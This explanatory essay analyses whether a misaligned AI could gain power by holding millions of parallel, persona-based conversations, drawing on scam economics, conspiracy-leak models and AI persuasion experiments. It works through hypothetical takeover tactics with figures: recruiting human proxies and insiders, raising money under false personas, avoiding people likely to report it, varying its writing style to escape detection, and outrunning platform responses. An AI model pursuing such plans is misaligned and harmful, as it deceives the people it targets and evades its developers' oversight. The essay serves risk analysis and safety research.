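# Millions of simultaneous tailored conversations as an AI's advantage in manipulation

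## The claim that an AI's advantage is the number of its conversations

A misaligned AI has goals that its developers and users did not intend. Researchers in AI safety have long asked how such a system could gain power, since it would start without a body, a bank account or any legal standing. One common answer is that it would work through people, who could send it money, rent servers for it, campaign on its behalf, or misuse the access their jobs give them. Why an AI would be especially good at getting such help is disputed. One view is that its advantage over a human manipulator would be the number of conversations it can hold. Many copies of a model, called *instances*, can run at the same time, so one model can hold a vast number of separate one-on-one conversations at once (*parallel conversations*). Each instance can present a different *persona* (a name, a history and a manner) and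 tailor what it writes to the person reading.

An older view holds that the AI would win people over by unmatched skill. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* described an AI with "cognitive superpowers", including social manipulation. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, summarizes the list, which also includes hacking, planning and weapons research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligence, tried to demonstrate the danger of manipulation with a game. He played an AI locked in a box, and tried to persuade a gatekeeper, by typing alone, to let him out. He reported that some gatekeepers did, though they had meant to keep him in, but he never published the transcripts. In both accounts, a single AI persuades a listener through exceptional skill, so a reader who doubts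 that such skill can exist has little reason to worry about either.

### The case from numbers

Karnofsky's own argument assumes no superpowers, only an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do. Training such a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the owner of the computers that trained it could then use them to run many copies. Cold Takes estimates that they could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, which is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. That many copies could earn money, buy more hardware and recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. The allies matter because they can own property and rent servers, and the authorities would find it hard to detect an AI behind a human owner.

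In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky said that one can make the entire case for concern while assuming that AI will never be smarter than a human. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, regretted that this "sheer numbers argument" had received so little attention, because many people stop listening once they doubt the part about superintelligence.

Karnofsky's copies could be used for many things besides persuasion. Beth Barnes, an AI-safety researcher, had applied the point to persuasion the year before, in 2021. She started with evidence that existing techniques are weak. About 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, and where propaganda had a measurable effect on votes, the effect was often one or two *percentage points* (pp; a rise from 40% to 42% is 2 pp). But those campaigns mostly reached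 each person for minutes a week. Barnes thought that friends and partners, who have years, influence people much more, though she admitted that good data are hard to find. In her view, persuasion is limited by a shortage of personalised interaction time. An AI of ordinary charm could supply as much of that time as people would accept, and its effect might be comparable to that of an opinionated and charismatic spouse.

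Barnes was thinking mainly about what persuasive products might do to a society before any AI could plan a takeover. She gave 30% odds that a companion chatbot of this kind would be possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategy, and called her numbers "very made-up". Cheap conversation would ease her bottleneck by allowing both more hours with each person and conversations with more people. The evidence for the effect of more hours concerns spouses and close friends, so it is of little use in judging the effect of reaching more people.

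In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects that the computers behind a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks the computing clusters projected for about 2027 will be large enough. The instances could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate, and he lists "relationship building" among the jobs they might divide between them. His passage on propaganda concerns a different danger, rulers who use AI to keep their subjects loyal, and it emphasizes the depth of influence an agent could have by getting to know someone over years and shaping all of their opinions.

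Combining Barnes's bottleneck with these numbers gives an argument with five premises.

1. A conversation changes what people think or do more than a broadcast message does.
2. Human persuaders are scarce, because one person can give full attention to only a few others.
3. Copies of an AI model are cheap.
4. The copies can share what they learn about which approaches work.
5. Even a very low success rate, across a very large population, yields many helpers.

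Premises 1 and 2 are about people, and there is some support for the first. According to the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, experiments around the 2024 US presidential race and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland found that short conversations with a chatbot that argued for a candidate shifted preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. But changing someone's stated preference is very different from getting them to transfer money. The second premise holds for a lone con artist but less well for organisations. A political party or a fraud ring can hire hundreds of persuaders, so an AI's advantage over them is its lower cost.

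Premises 3 and 4 are technical. When one instance finds a good opening line, the model does not change, and the line does not pass to other instances until something writes it into a shared record or a developer retrains the model on the transcripts. Barnes thought persuasion was well suited to such training because the feedback comes quickly. She calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour to hold 30 million ten-minute practice chats and report their opinions after each one. She also recognized that what people say right after a chat is a poor guide to how they will act later.

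The arithmetic in Premise 5 is correct, since one success in 10,000 gives a thousand helpers from ten million conversations, but the premise also depends on assumptions about reach, conversion and reporting. *Reach* is the number of people whom the AI can contact and who stay to talk. *Conversion steps* are the stages between first contact and useful help, such as replying, giving money, joining a cause or misusing access, and the *conversion rate* at each step is the share of people who go on to the next. The *reporting rate* is the share of those approached who alert a platform, an employer or the authorities. The premise holds only if the conversion rates don't collapse once the AI has run through the easiest targets, the people who convert can do something useful, and the reports don't end the operation first.

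### What the number of conversations is not

Debates about AI persuasion tend to conflate four advantages. *Skill* is how well a persuader does with a given listener when time and information are equal. *Throughput* is how much text the persuader delivers per minute within one conversation. The third advantage is the number of conversations the persuader holds at once, and the fourth is *tailoring*, which means fitting the message to facts known or inferred about the listener.

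An AI's speed can easily be mistaken for skill. In a study of 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, described by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 462*, AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans, but an AI slowed to human speed only tied with them. The number of conversations, unlike speed, does not affect the usual kind of result. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues deployed 19 language models on 707 political issues in experiments with 76,977 people. Only software could plausibly have held that many conversations, but the average effect per conversation would be much the same with a tenth as many participants. The argument from numbers multiplies this average by the number of conversations, but experiments of this sort cannot show whether the effect would stay the same at the larger scale.

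The more people a human speaks to, the less he can tailor what he says to each of them, so combining tailoring with large numbers would be new. A politician addressing a crowd has to say things that most of it will accept, or speak vaguely enough that everyone hears agreement. In private, the same politician could agree with each voter about whatever that voter cares about most, but only a model with enough instances would have time to do this with millions of voters. Voters who compare notes may then find that they were told incompatible things, a risk that a vague speech avoids.

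Persuasion, in the narrow sense, offers reasons that a listener can inspect and reject. Manipulation works by hiding who is speaking or why, by inventing evidence, or by exploiting fear, loneliness or haste so that the listener never weighs the reasons. Most of the experiments measure how far people's opinions moved, which doesn't show whether persuasion or manipulation moved them. A false persona makes a conversation manipulative even when every argument in it is sound, because the listener is judging a speaker who does not exist. This matters for the argument from numbers because a misaligned AI would often have to conceal what it is, and a suspicious listener can check every concealed identity.

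An AI can use many instances in two ways. It can spread them out, with one persona for each of a million targets, or concentrate them on one person. For example, a thousand instances could research a single official, draft and compare replies, and rehearse the next exchange while the official is still reading the last message, all behind one friendly persona. Several personas could also approach the same official and appear to confirm one another's stories. Spreading out increases reach and works by finding people who are already easy to persuade, while concentration tries to raise the conversion rate for one particular person. The five premises support the first use. The second is closer to the older picture, in which a large staff stands in for genius, and whether it works depends on how much extra preparation improves a conversation, which can't be inferred from the number of instances.

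### The scale that chatbots have reached

Chatbots already hold a very large number of conversations at once. OpenAI's ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in late September 2026, by the company's count, according to the Russian news item *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (ПРАЙМ, 2026). OpenAI had put the number at more than 900 million earlier that year, and it was 100 million in November 2023, according to the table of past figures in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The weekly count allows a rough guess at the number of simultaneous conversations. If each user spent ten minutes a week in conversation, an assumption made only for illustration, about 1.2 million conversations would be open at once on average.

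So the hardware for premise 3 exists. The user numbers don't show whether an AI could reach people for its own purposes, because those 1.2 billion people start the conversations themselves. They choose the subject, know that they are talking to a machine, and come for help with something. An AI that wanted to use this channel would already have an audience and its trust, but it would have to steer these conversations toward its own ends on servers owned by a company that can read the logs. Outside the channel, an AI would escape that company's oversight but have to build an audience from nothing. It would have to write to strangers, most of whom ignore messages from people they don't know, and it would need a persona that gave them some reason to answer.

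### A portfolio of proxies

The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* goes furthest in applying the argument from numbers to political power. It reasons that since human beings have taken over countries, an AI could pick a human proxy and help that person do it. More realistically, the AI could pick a "portfolio of human proxies" and put more effort behind those who make progress. Most people with such ambitions fail, and success depends partly on luck, but an AI that backs many candidates, like an investor in start-ups, needs only a few of them to be lucky. The AI can use its conversations to find people who already want to rule, so it does not have to talk an ordinary person into wanting to.

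The essay grew out of a debate with a friend who held that power is something like an efficient market, in which rivals notice an unusual bid for power and push back, and that societies, unlike software, adapt to new tricks. The essay's reply is that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte succeeded anyway. Their success shows that pushback sometimes fails, but not that anyone could make it fail on purpose. A large portfolio also gives rivals more to notice than a single conspirator would.

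Other sceptics doubt that an AI could become much more persuasive than people are. Persuading others and resisting persuasion have long mattered to human survival and reproduction, so there may be few easy gains left for a machine to find. Social situations are also noisy, and people resist when they sense hostile intent. On this view, individual persuasion has a low ceiling, and past a modest level of competence, a salesperson's results depend mostly on finding the right audience and making many attempts. If that is correct, it seriously weakens the older idea of the irresistible talker but has little effect on the argument from numbers, which is about audiences and attempts. The ceiling still matters where the AI cannot choose its audience. If only a dozen people hold the access it needs, and none of them is easy to persuade, a million conversations with other people do not help.

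The essay runs into this difficulty too. Its evidence that people are easy to sway comes from users who developed delusions in long exchanges with chatbots and wrecked their lives over them, and it grants that these users are probably more mentally ill than average. One reader commented that the young engineers and security experts whose help would be most valuable seem surprisingly resistant to emotional attachment to an AI. This is an impression with no survey behind it, but it suggests that the people most easily swayed through mass conversations differ from the people a power-seeking AI would want. The essay names the heads of the AI companies as the most valuable targets. There are only a handful of them, so that version of the plan again depends on the AI's skill.

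How much an AI gains from holding many conversations therefore depends on what it wants from people. It gains most when raising money, because people give to strangers online every day, small sums add up, and it hardly matters who gives. Recruiting supporters takes longer, since a supporter has to keep acting after the conversation ends, but one supporter can still replace another. Numbers help less in cultivating an *insider*, a person whose job gives access to systems, secrets or decisions that outsiders lack. Few people qualify, many of them have had training in whom to distrust, and one who reports being approached can alert the employer to all the other approaches.

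## What happens to costs, converts and exposure when conversations multiply

A persuader who starts with strangers loses people at every conversion step, so the number of helpers at the end is a product:

converts = people contacted × share who reply × share who stay × share who act

In an invented example, an AI writes to 20 million strangers and 5% reply, which opens a million conversations. One in ten of those people is still talking when the AI makes its request, and one in a thousand of those remaining does what it asks. That gives 100 converts, or one for every 10,000 conversations.

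Parallel conversations raise only the first factor, the number of people contacted. Spammers could already send millions of messages, but a message is wasted if nobody has time to answer the reply, so the number of contacts worth making depends on how many conversations the sender can hold. Running more instances raises that limit. It does not make a given stranger more likely to reply, stay or act, because that depends on skill, tailoring and who the stranger is. Since the formula is a product, doubling the share of people who take any one of those steps has the same effect as doubling the number contacted.

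The number of people to persuade is also limited. At the rates above, writing to all eight billion people on earth would yield 40,000 converts, but the rates would fall long before that. A sensible persuader starts with the people most likely to be persuaded, so each further million contacts yields fewer converts than the last. If only 2,000 people in a country would ever do what the AI wants, another million conversations will find almost nobody once it has found most of them.

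### Why fraudsters turn most people away

Email fraudsters faced this problem well before language models, and Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, worked out how they should handle it. His paper *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) starts from a puzzle about emails that promise a share of a hidden fortune. In one online catalogue of these emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money, although many readers take the name as a warning and the fraudsters could easily have named another country.

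Herley calls a person *viable* if a full attempt on that person would end in payment. Let *d* be the fraction of viable people in a population, *G* the net gain from each success and *C* the cost of each failed attempt. A fraudster who tries everyone earns, on average per person,

d × G − (1 − d) × C

which is positive only when

d > C / (G + C)

If one person in a hundred is viable, a success has to bring in 99 times what a failed attempt costs.

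Below that threshold the fraudster cannot afford to try everyone and has to guess who is viable. In one of Herley's examples, a success brings in nine times what a failure costs. Shown one viable and one non-viable person, the fraudster can tell which is which nine times in ten. If one person in ten is viable, he profits most by trying 82% of the viable people. If only one in a hundred is viable, he profits most by trying 34% of them. There are then a tenth as many viable people, but about a twenty-fourth as many victims. The other viable people escape because reaching them would mean wasting time on too many people who would never pay.

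This explains why he mentions Nigeria. The first email costs almost nothing to send, and the labour begins when somebody answers. People who exchange messages for a week and then back out waste that labour, and an absurd story puts most of them off at the start. Herley thinks a more plausible email would bring in more replies, including more from viable people, but less profit. In terms of the chain, the fraudster lowers the share of people who reply to raise the share of those repliers who act.

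Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, applied this reasoning to language models. They argued that the labour of persuading those who reply limits scams run by people. If a model carries on the correspondence, one scammer with a laptop can run hundreds or thousands of cons in parallel and no longer needs to scare off the doubtful. They also expected a flexible, well-read chatbot to fool people who would not fall for a Nigerian prince email. This second claim is about skill, and the first could hold even if it is false. Their essay, written for *Wired*, is a forecast and contains no measurements. An economic analysis in *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) similarly concludes that the models cut the cost of fraudulent emails, including those written for one particular recipient, and so make them more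 attractive to send.

Before language models, attacks were rarely both cheap and tailored. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, called an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds little to the cost, as with spam. He considered attacks that use knowledge of the target non-scalable, along with the long correspondence that follows a Nigerian scam email, because each new target takes more work. A model that can do that work for a few cents brings such attacks much closer to being scalable.

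### The price of one conversation

The AI's replies in one conversation cost about 3.5 cents, assuming a price of $15 per million output tokens, which is an ordinary list price for a capable model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of six turns per conversation and an average AI reply of 294 words, so six replies come to 1,764 words. Models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At roughly four tokens to three words, the replies amount to about 2,350 tokens.

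The model also has to read the conversation so far before it writes each new reply. Over six turns it rereads 15 of its own replies, counting repeats, or about 5,900 tokens. Developers charge less for reading than for writing, and at an assumed $3 per million tokens this adds just under two cents. The listener's messages and the model's instructions add a little more. Five cents per conversation is a reasonable working figure, so a million conversations would cost about $50,000.

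The conversations in that study lasted a median of 14 minutes, which would cost about £33, or very roughly $40, at the £140 an hour paid to its professional canvassers. Suppose a convert is worth $1,000 to the persuader. By Herley's formula, approaching everyone is then profitable for a human only if at least one listener in 26 is viable, and for the AI if about one in 20,000 is. The AI could therefore profitably approach whole populations that no human fraudster could afford to talk to.

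Even at five cents a conversation, one convert in 10,000 conversations means each convert costs $500, so an AI that wanted donations would lose money unless the average donor gave more than that. The five-cent estimate covers only a short chat. A persuader who needs weeks of contact pays for many more replies, and the cost of rereading the conversation grows faster than its length unless the operator shortens or summarizes the record. Accounts, phone numbers and research on the listener cost extra. An AI running on hardware it has stolen or already controls would pay no list price, but each conversation would take computing power away from other uses.

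Herley argued that no attack is entirely free. If one were, attackers would hit every target continuously, and spam would crowd out all other traffic. He also showed that reaching people and profiting from them are different problems. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves with stolen passwords need "money mules", people who accept the money and send it on in a form that can't be reversed. Each mule is good for one or two transfers, so the supply of mules limits the business far more than the supply of passwords. In 2010 a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. An AI that persuaded a great many donors could face the same shortage of mules when it tried to collect and keep the money.

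Cheap conversations might also help a fraudster learn to tell viable people from the rest. He needs examples of viable people to do this, and where they are rare he cannot find enough. Herley guessed that a very accurate method might require hundreds of examples. If one conversation in 10,000 produced a convert, an AI would collect 300 examples for about $150,000 and could then choose its next targets better. But there may be no observable difference between the 300 and everyone else, and more conversations would not guarantee one.

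### When the people approached report it

Herley's model leaves out the danger of getting caught, which he took to be negligible for internet fraudsters, and treats cost as their main limit. For an AI that has to hide from its developer, the main limit is probably exposure, because conversations cost it very little and getting caught could end the whole operation.

The invented conversion rate of 1 in 10,000 can be set beside an equally invented reporting rate of 1 in 1,000. Nobody has measured either for an AI seeking power. A million conversations then produce 100 converts and 1,000 reports. If the AI holds its conversations one at a time and the first report stops it, it can expect

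(1/10,000) ÷ (1/1,000) = 0.1 converts

before that happens. Its chance of getting even one convert first is about 9%. The number of conversations it would have been able to hold has no effect on this figure, which depends only on how the two rates compare.

Holding the conversations at the same time changes the result because nobody reacts to a report at once. Someone has to read it, believe it and close the accounts. If the AI completes *v* conversations a day and the reaction takes *T* days, the expected total becomes

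converts ≈ 0.1 + v × T / 10,000

One instance working around the clock completes about a hundred 14-minute conversations a day, so at one convert per 10,000 conversations, a one-day delay gains it 0.01 of a convert. Enough instances to complete a million conversations a day would gain 100 converts. When many conversations run in parallel, most finish before anyone acts on the first complaint.

This advantage is smaller in practice than in the formula. The AI can write to 20 million people within an hour, but some will take days to answer, and the first suspicious reader may report the message within minutes. The advantage also depends on converts giving help that is quick and hard to undo. A signature on a petition usually stays there, but a bank can often recall a payment, and a recruit who has promised to act next month may learn about the manipulation from the news and back out before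 then.

Larger campaigns also attract more attention. Herley made this point about all scalable attacks, since anything that reaches millions of people is hard to miss and alerts both defenders and competitors. A platform may ignore a single complaint, so a slow campaign that draws one every ten days could last for months. A thousand complaints in a day, describing similar messages from new accounts, would be much harder to overlook. The AI therefore has to choose between going slowly, which might keep it from ever looking like a campaign, and going fast enough to finish before the platform responds. The better choice depends on how quickly platforms connect complaints with one another.

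Reports can also go into Herley's formula as part of the cost. Suppose each report leads a platform to close accounts that would take $10,000 to replace. At one report per thousand conversations, reports would add an average of $10 to the cost of each conversation, 200 times the price of the tokens. If one conversation in 10,000 produced a convert, each convert would have to be worth about $100,000 to break even, instead of $500. Under these assumptions, making the model cheaper to run would hardly matter, and the AI would do better to choose people who are unlikely to report it. That would give it a reason to return to openings that put sceptics off, this time because sceptics are more likely to report it.

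Defenders can exploit this too. Herley suggested flooding fraudsters with plausible but fake targets, as hobbyists called scam-baiters do when they waste fraudsters' time with long, pointless correspondence. Wasting time does little harm to a persuader that pays five cents a conversation. But a fake target is still a serious threat if it is certain to save the transcript and give it to investigators.

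### Copies that fail together

The arithmetic so far is based on every conversation being independent of the others, which is doubtful for instances of one model. They share the same *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, so they tend to share habits too, such as favourite phrases, a way of building a paragraph, or a typical answer to an awkward question. Personas change the name and history, and often the tone, but may leave many of these habits unchanged. A hundred human fraudsters differ more from one another, so a detective who learns to recognize one is little closer to recognizing the rest.

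It follows that the conversations can be exposed together, though this is an inference and not a measured result. A platform that has one confirmed transcript can search its other accounts for the same style. A trick question that makes one instance drop its persona will probably work on many others. Shared servers, payment routes and account-registration habits would link the conversations even if the writing did not.

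Losing one conversation in a thousand to a report would matter little by itself, but each report also gives investigators a chance to find a pattern that identifies all the conversations. Suppose that chance is 1%. After one report they very probably haven't found the pattern, but after a thousand, if the chances are independent, they almost certainly have.

An operator could reduce the risk by having instances write in deliberately different ways or by using several unrelated models, but both precautions complicate the campaign. An opening that works for one copy of a model will usually work for the rest, although the same similarity exposes them. Unrelated models would not respond identically to the same instructions, so an approach that one had learned might work less well for another.

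### Recruits who have to keep a secret

Some helpers know that they are part of something hidden, and any of them may talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled this danger in order to test conspiracy theories such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. He assumed that participants mostly want to keep the secret and that a single leak, deliberate or accidental, exposes the whole scheme. If *N* people know the secret and each has a probability *p* of leaking it in a year, the chance of exposure within *t* years is

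L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the *N* people leaks in a given year. Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out: the PRISM surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis, and misleading forensic work at the FBI. His lowest estimate, from PRISM, was about 4 leaks per million people per year, and his highest, from the FBI, was 245. Using the lowest, he calculated that the risk of exposure would be 5% if about 2,500 people kept a secret for five years, or if 1,257 people kept one for ten.

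Putting both estimates into his formula gives these risks over five years:

| Recruits who know the secret | Risk at the lowest estimate | Risk at the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |

The two columns differ enough that neither should be taken too seriously. Critics also found a mistake in Grimes's equation. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), the journal's handling editor argued that the conclusions should still hold, and one critic replied that if a major error leaves a conclusion unchanged, the method itself should be re-examined. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, conceded that the equation was wrong for groups whose size changes over time but maintained that his conclusions stood. The equation is unchanged for groups of constant size, like those in the table.

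The estimates of *p* are a bigger problem. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, pointed out that all three secrets came out, and nobody can count those that never did, so the estimates could overstate how likely people are to leak. But Grimes also counted entire institutions as conspirators, including all 30,000 employees of the NSA, most of whom may have known nothing about PRISM. He did this deliberately, to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. If only 300 of them knew, the same calculation would make each one a hundred times more likely to leak. The two errors push in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger. Hagen also reports an objection by the philosopher M Dentith that the people who revealed the three secrets were not conspirators at all, though Hagen adds that they did work inside the institutions.

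A conspiracy can also succeed before it is exposed. Hagen, drawing on the philosopher David Coady, notes that secrecy has to last only until the conspirators have what they want. An AI that needed its recruits to stay quiet for a week would face a far smaller risk of exposure than the five-year risk in the table.

Many of an AI's helpers would have no secret to leak. Someone who gives money to an invented charity believes it is real, and Grimes agrees that only people who know of a deception count towards *N*. An AI could also divide its work so that each recruit knew about only one small task. But it could not count on the loyalty that Grimes assumed, because a person who discovers that a friend was a persona has little reason to protect the AI behind it.

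His model also leaves out everyone who was approached and refused. In the invented campaign, Grimes's two estimates give 100 recruits who all knew the secret between a 0.04% and a 2.4% chance of exposing it in a year. The million conversations needed to find them would have produced a thousand reports. If the invented reporting rate is even roughly right, the search for recruits is much more likely to expose the AI than the recruits are.

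### Any willing person, or one particular person

These calculations all assume that one helper can replace another, as donors and petition signers can. When that is true, the AI can make up for a very low conversion rate by contacting more people, and it loses little when someone refuses, as long as that person stays quiet.

Other steps need one particular person, such as the only administrator who can approve an account. The AI then contacts one person, however many instances it is running, and its chance of success is the product of the three shares, which is 1 in 200,000 at the rates in the opening example. To have a realistic chance, the AI would have to raise that figure many thousandfold through skill, research or a better choice of persona. Spare instances can help it prepare, but they cannot find a replacement if the attempt fails, and a second approach would reach someone who is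 already wary.

Some steps fall between these extremes because any member of a small group could perform them. Suppose 50 employees have the access an AI needs and one of them would be enough. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one does is 0.5%. If a more skilful approach raises each person's chance to 5%, it becomes 92%. The AI benefits here from both the number of conversations and their quality, but the group is also small enough for a warning to reach everyone. If each of the 50 has a 10% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that nobody does is only about 0.5%. Both calculations assume that the employees respond independently, but colleagues may talk to one another.

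A plan can include some steps that many people can contribute to and others that depend on one particular person. Gifts from a thousand strangers might pay for servers while the plan still needs one administrator's approval. If that administrator refuses, money from another thousand strangers won't help unless it can buy a way around the approval.

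## Raising money and signatures: the canvasser and petition experiments

Raising money and collecting signatures are tasks for which one helper is as good as another, and researchers have measured AI's performance at both unusually well. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with human persuaders. The five-cent estimate above draws on its chat lengths. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The team released its results in June 2026 and a revised version in November. The paper covers 18,978 conversations across four experiments, three on opinions and one on charitable giving.

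### How people did against the AI

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and earned about £12 an hour. In the first three experiments, each participant began by rating their agreement with a proposal for British policy, such as raising the state pension age or allowing more immigrants, on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them a human or AI persuader for a text chat of up to ten turns, and afterwards they rated the proposal again. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. The researchers compared each group's change in ratings with that of a control group, which chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. An effect of 5 pp here means that opinions moved by an average of five points on the scale, not that 5% of people changed sides.

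The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the researchers told all of them to argue mainly with information. The human persuaders included 132 ordinary Prolific users. To find more talented amateurs, the researchers held a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and took 87 of the best. They also recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals and spent about eight paid hours researching them. For the third experiment, the team hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The top performers in every group except the ordinary Prolific users won up to £1,000.

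| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific users | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The AI shifted opinions by 12.9 pp on average. The figures in the last row add up to more than that because they compare the coached debaters only with the AI in their own experiment, where the AI did slightly better. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how far each of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments shifted opinions. The best of them, a coached debater, reached 9.9 pp, while the AI averaged 13.9 pp in those experiments.

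Some of the rules held the humans back. They could not paste in prepared text, and they had to wait for their partner's reply before they started typing. Everyone was also writing to a stranger. A canvasser used to talking to people face to face, or a friend the listener already trusts, might do better than these results suggest.

### The AI at human speed

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took them about a minute and a half to write. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. The second experiment tested how much of the AI's lead came from this difference in throughput.

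The researchers first tried to make the human debaters more persuasive by giving 43 of them a tool for practising against the AI that had beaten them. The tool also showed them their old transcripts, how far each conversation had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. After eight hours with it, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but their effect on opinions rose by only 1.0 percentage point, which could easily be chance.

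The researchers then limited the AI's messages to about 51 words on average and made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 pp to 0.0 pp, with a margin of error of less than 2 pp.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the unrestricted AI is more persuasive because it fits more claims into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims per chat, compared with about 12 for the slowed version. Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell only about half as much. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

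This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The restriction changed both the length and the speed of the messages, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The debaters' numbers also fit the explanation poorly. If coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% rise, the coached debaters made between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and did no better. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or each additional claim adds less than the one before.

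The claims don't have to be true, either. Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield whose commentary appears in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, considers persuasion by facts good news for human reasonableness, since it involves no sinister magic. That is reassuring as long as the facts are sound. Some models in the experiments were more accurate on average than the humans, but others were far less accurate. A misaligned AI could make up claims as quickly as it could recall true ones, and few listeners would check 37 claims in 15 minutes.

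None of these experiments tested parallel conversations, but the availability of human persuaders did limit how many conversations took place. Participants whom the software assigned to a human were less likely to get a conversation at all, because a persuader had to be free.

The slowed AI's tie with the debaters still matters a great deal to the argument from numbers, because only the AI can be copied. At 14 minutes a chat, the 43 coached debaters would need about three years of full-time work to hold a million conversations between them. Training more debaters would mean finding more people of championship standard and preparing each one for days, while an operator can get more of the slowed AI by starting more instances.

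The slowed AI also better represents an AI posing as a human. Nobody types 294 words in under a second, so an AI that did would give itself away, and participants did rate the slowed version as more human. An AI in disguise would therefore probably have to give up most of the unrestricted models' lead over the debaters. The delays themselves would matter little, since it could run other conversations in the meantime. It would still be roughly as persuasive as a well-prepared champion debater, in as many conversations as its hardware allowed.

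### A pound for Save the Children

In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and, after a chat, could donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model that had done best in the earlier experiments. Others talked to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm. The researchers chose the charity to suit the canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers competed for the same prizes as before. A control group again chatted about something else and could also donate afterward.

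The researchers told the AI to use one approach, giving concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. A typical conversation took five turns and ten minutes.

People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of their bonus than the control group did, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 points more. The bonus was £1, so each point is a penny per person. These figures come from the revised paper. The first version had 17.2 and 6.4 points, so early accounts such as Clark's report a smaller lead for the AI.

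The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. Participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven fundraising techniques the researchers asked about, including six it had not been instructed to use, such as helping people plan exactly how they would give or leading them from small commitments to larger ones. Participants also found the AI more empathetic. Its lead in fundraising may therefore depend less on the volume of claims than its lead in changing opinions does. The researchers did not run a slowed AI in this experiment, so nobody knows whether one would still have beaten the canvassers.

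*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) analyses 1,017 conversations from a 2019 dataset in which people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, tried to persuade one another to give part of their task earnings to the same charity. The design is popular because donations are easy to observe, but it limits them to tiny sums.

### What a million such conversations would raise

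If a million conversations each raised as much as the AI's did, the total would be

1,000,000 × £0.213 = £213,000

At the canvassers' rate, a million conversations would raise £66,000. The costs differ much more than the amounts raised. By the five-cent estimate, a million AI conversations would cost about £40,000, so the AI would still break even if each one raised only a fifth as much. Ten minutes of a canvasser's time at £140 an hour costs £23, or £23 million for a million conversations. No charity would pay people at that rate to collect pennies over text chat, but it could afford to use an AI. This is consistent with premise 3, that copies are cheap.

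The £213,000 is an upper illustration, though, and a real campaign of the same size would probably raise much less.

The donors had just received the pound, had made no plans for it, and could keep whatever they did not give. Getting people to give a pound from their own bank account is harder, and they would also have to enter their card details.

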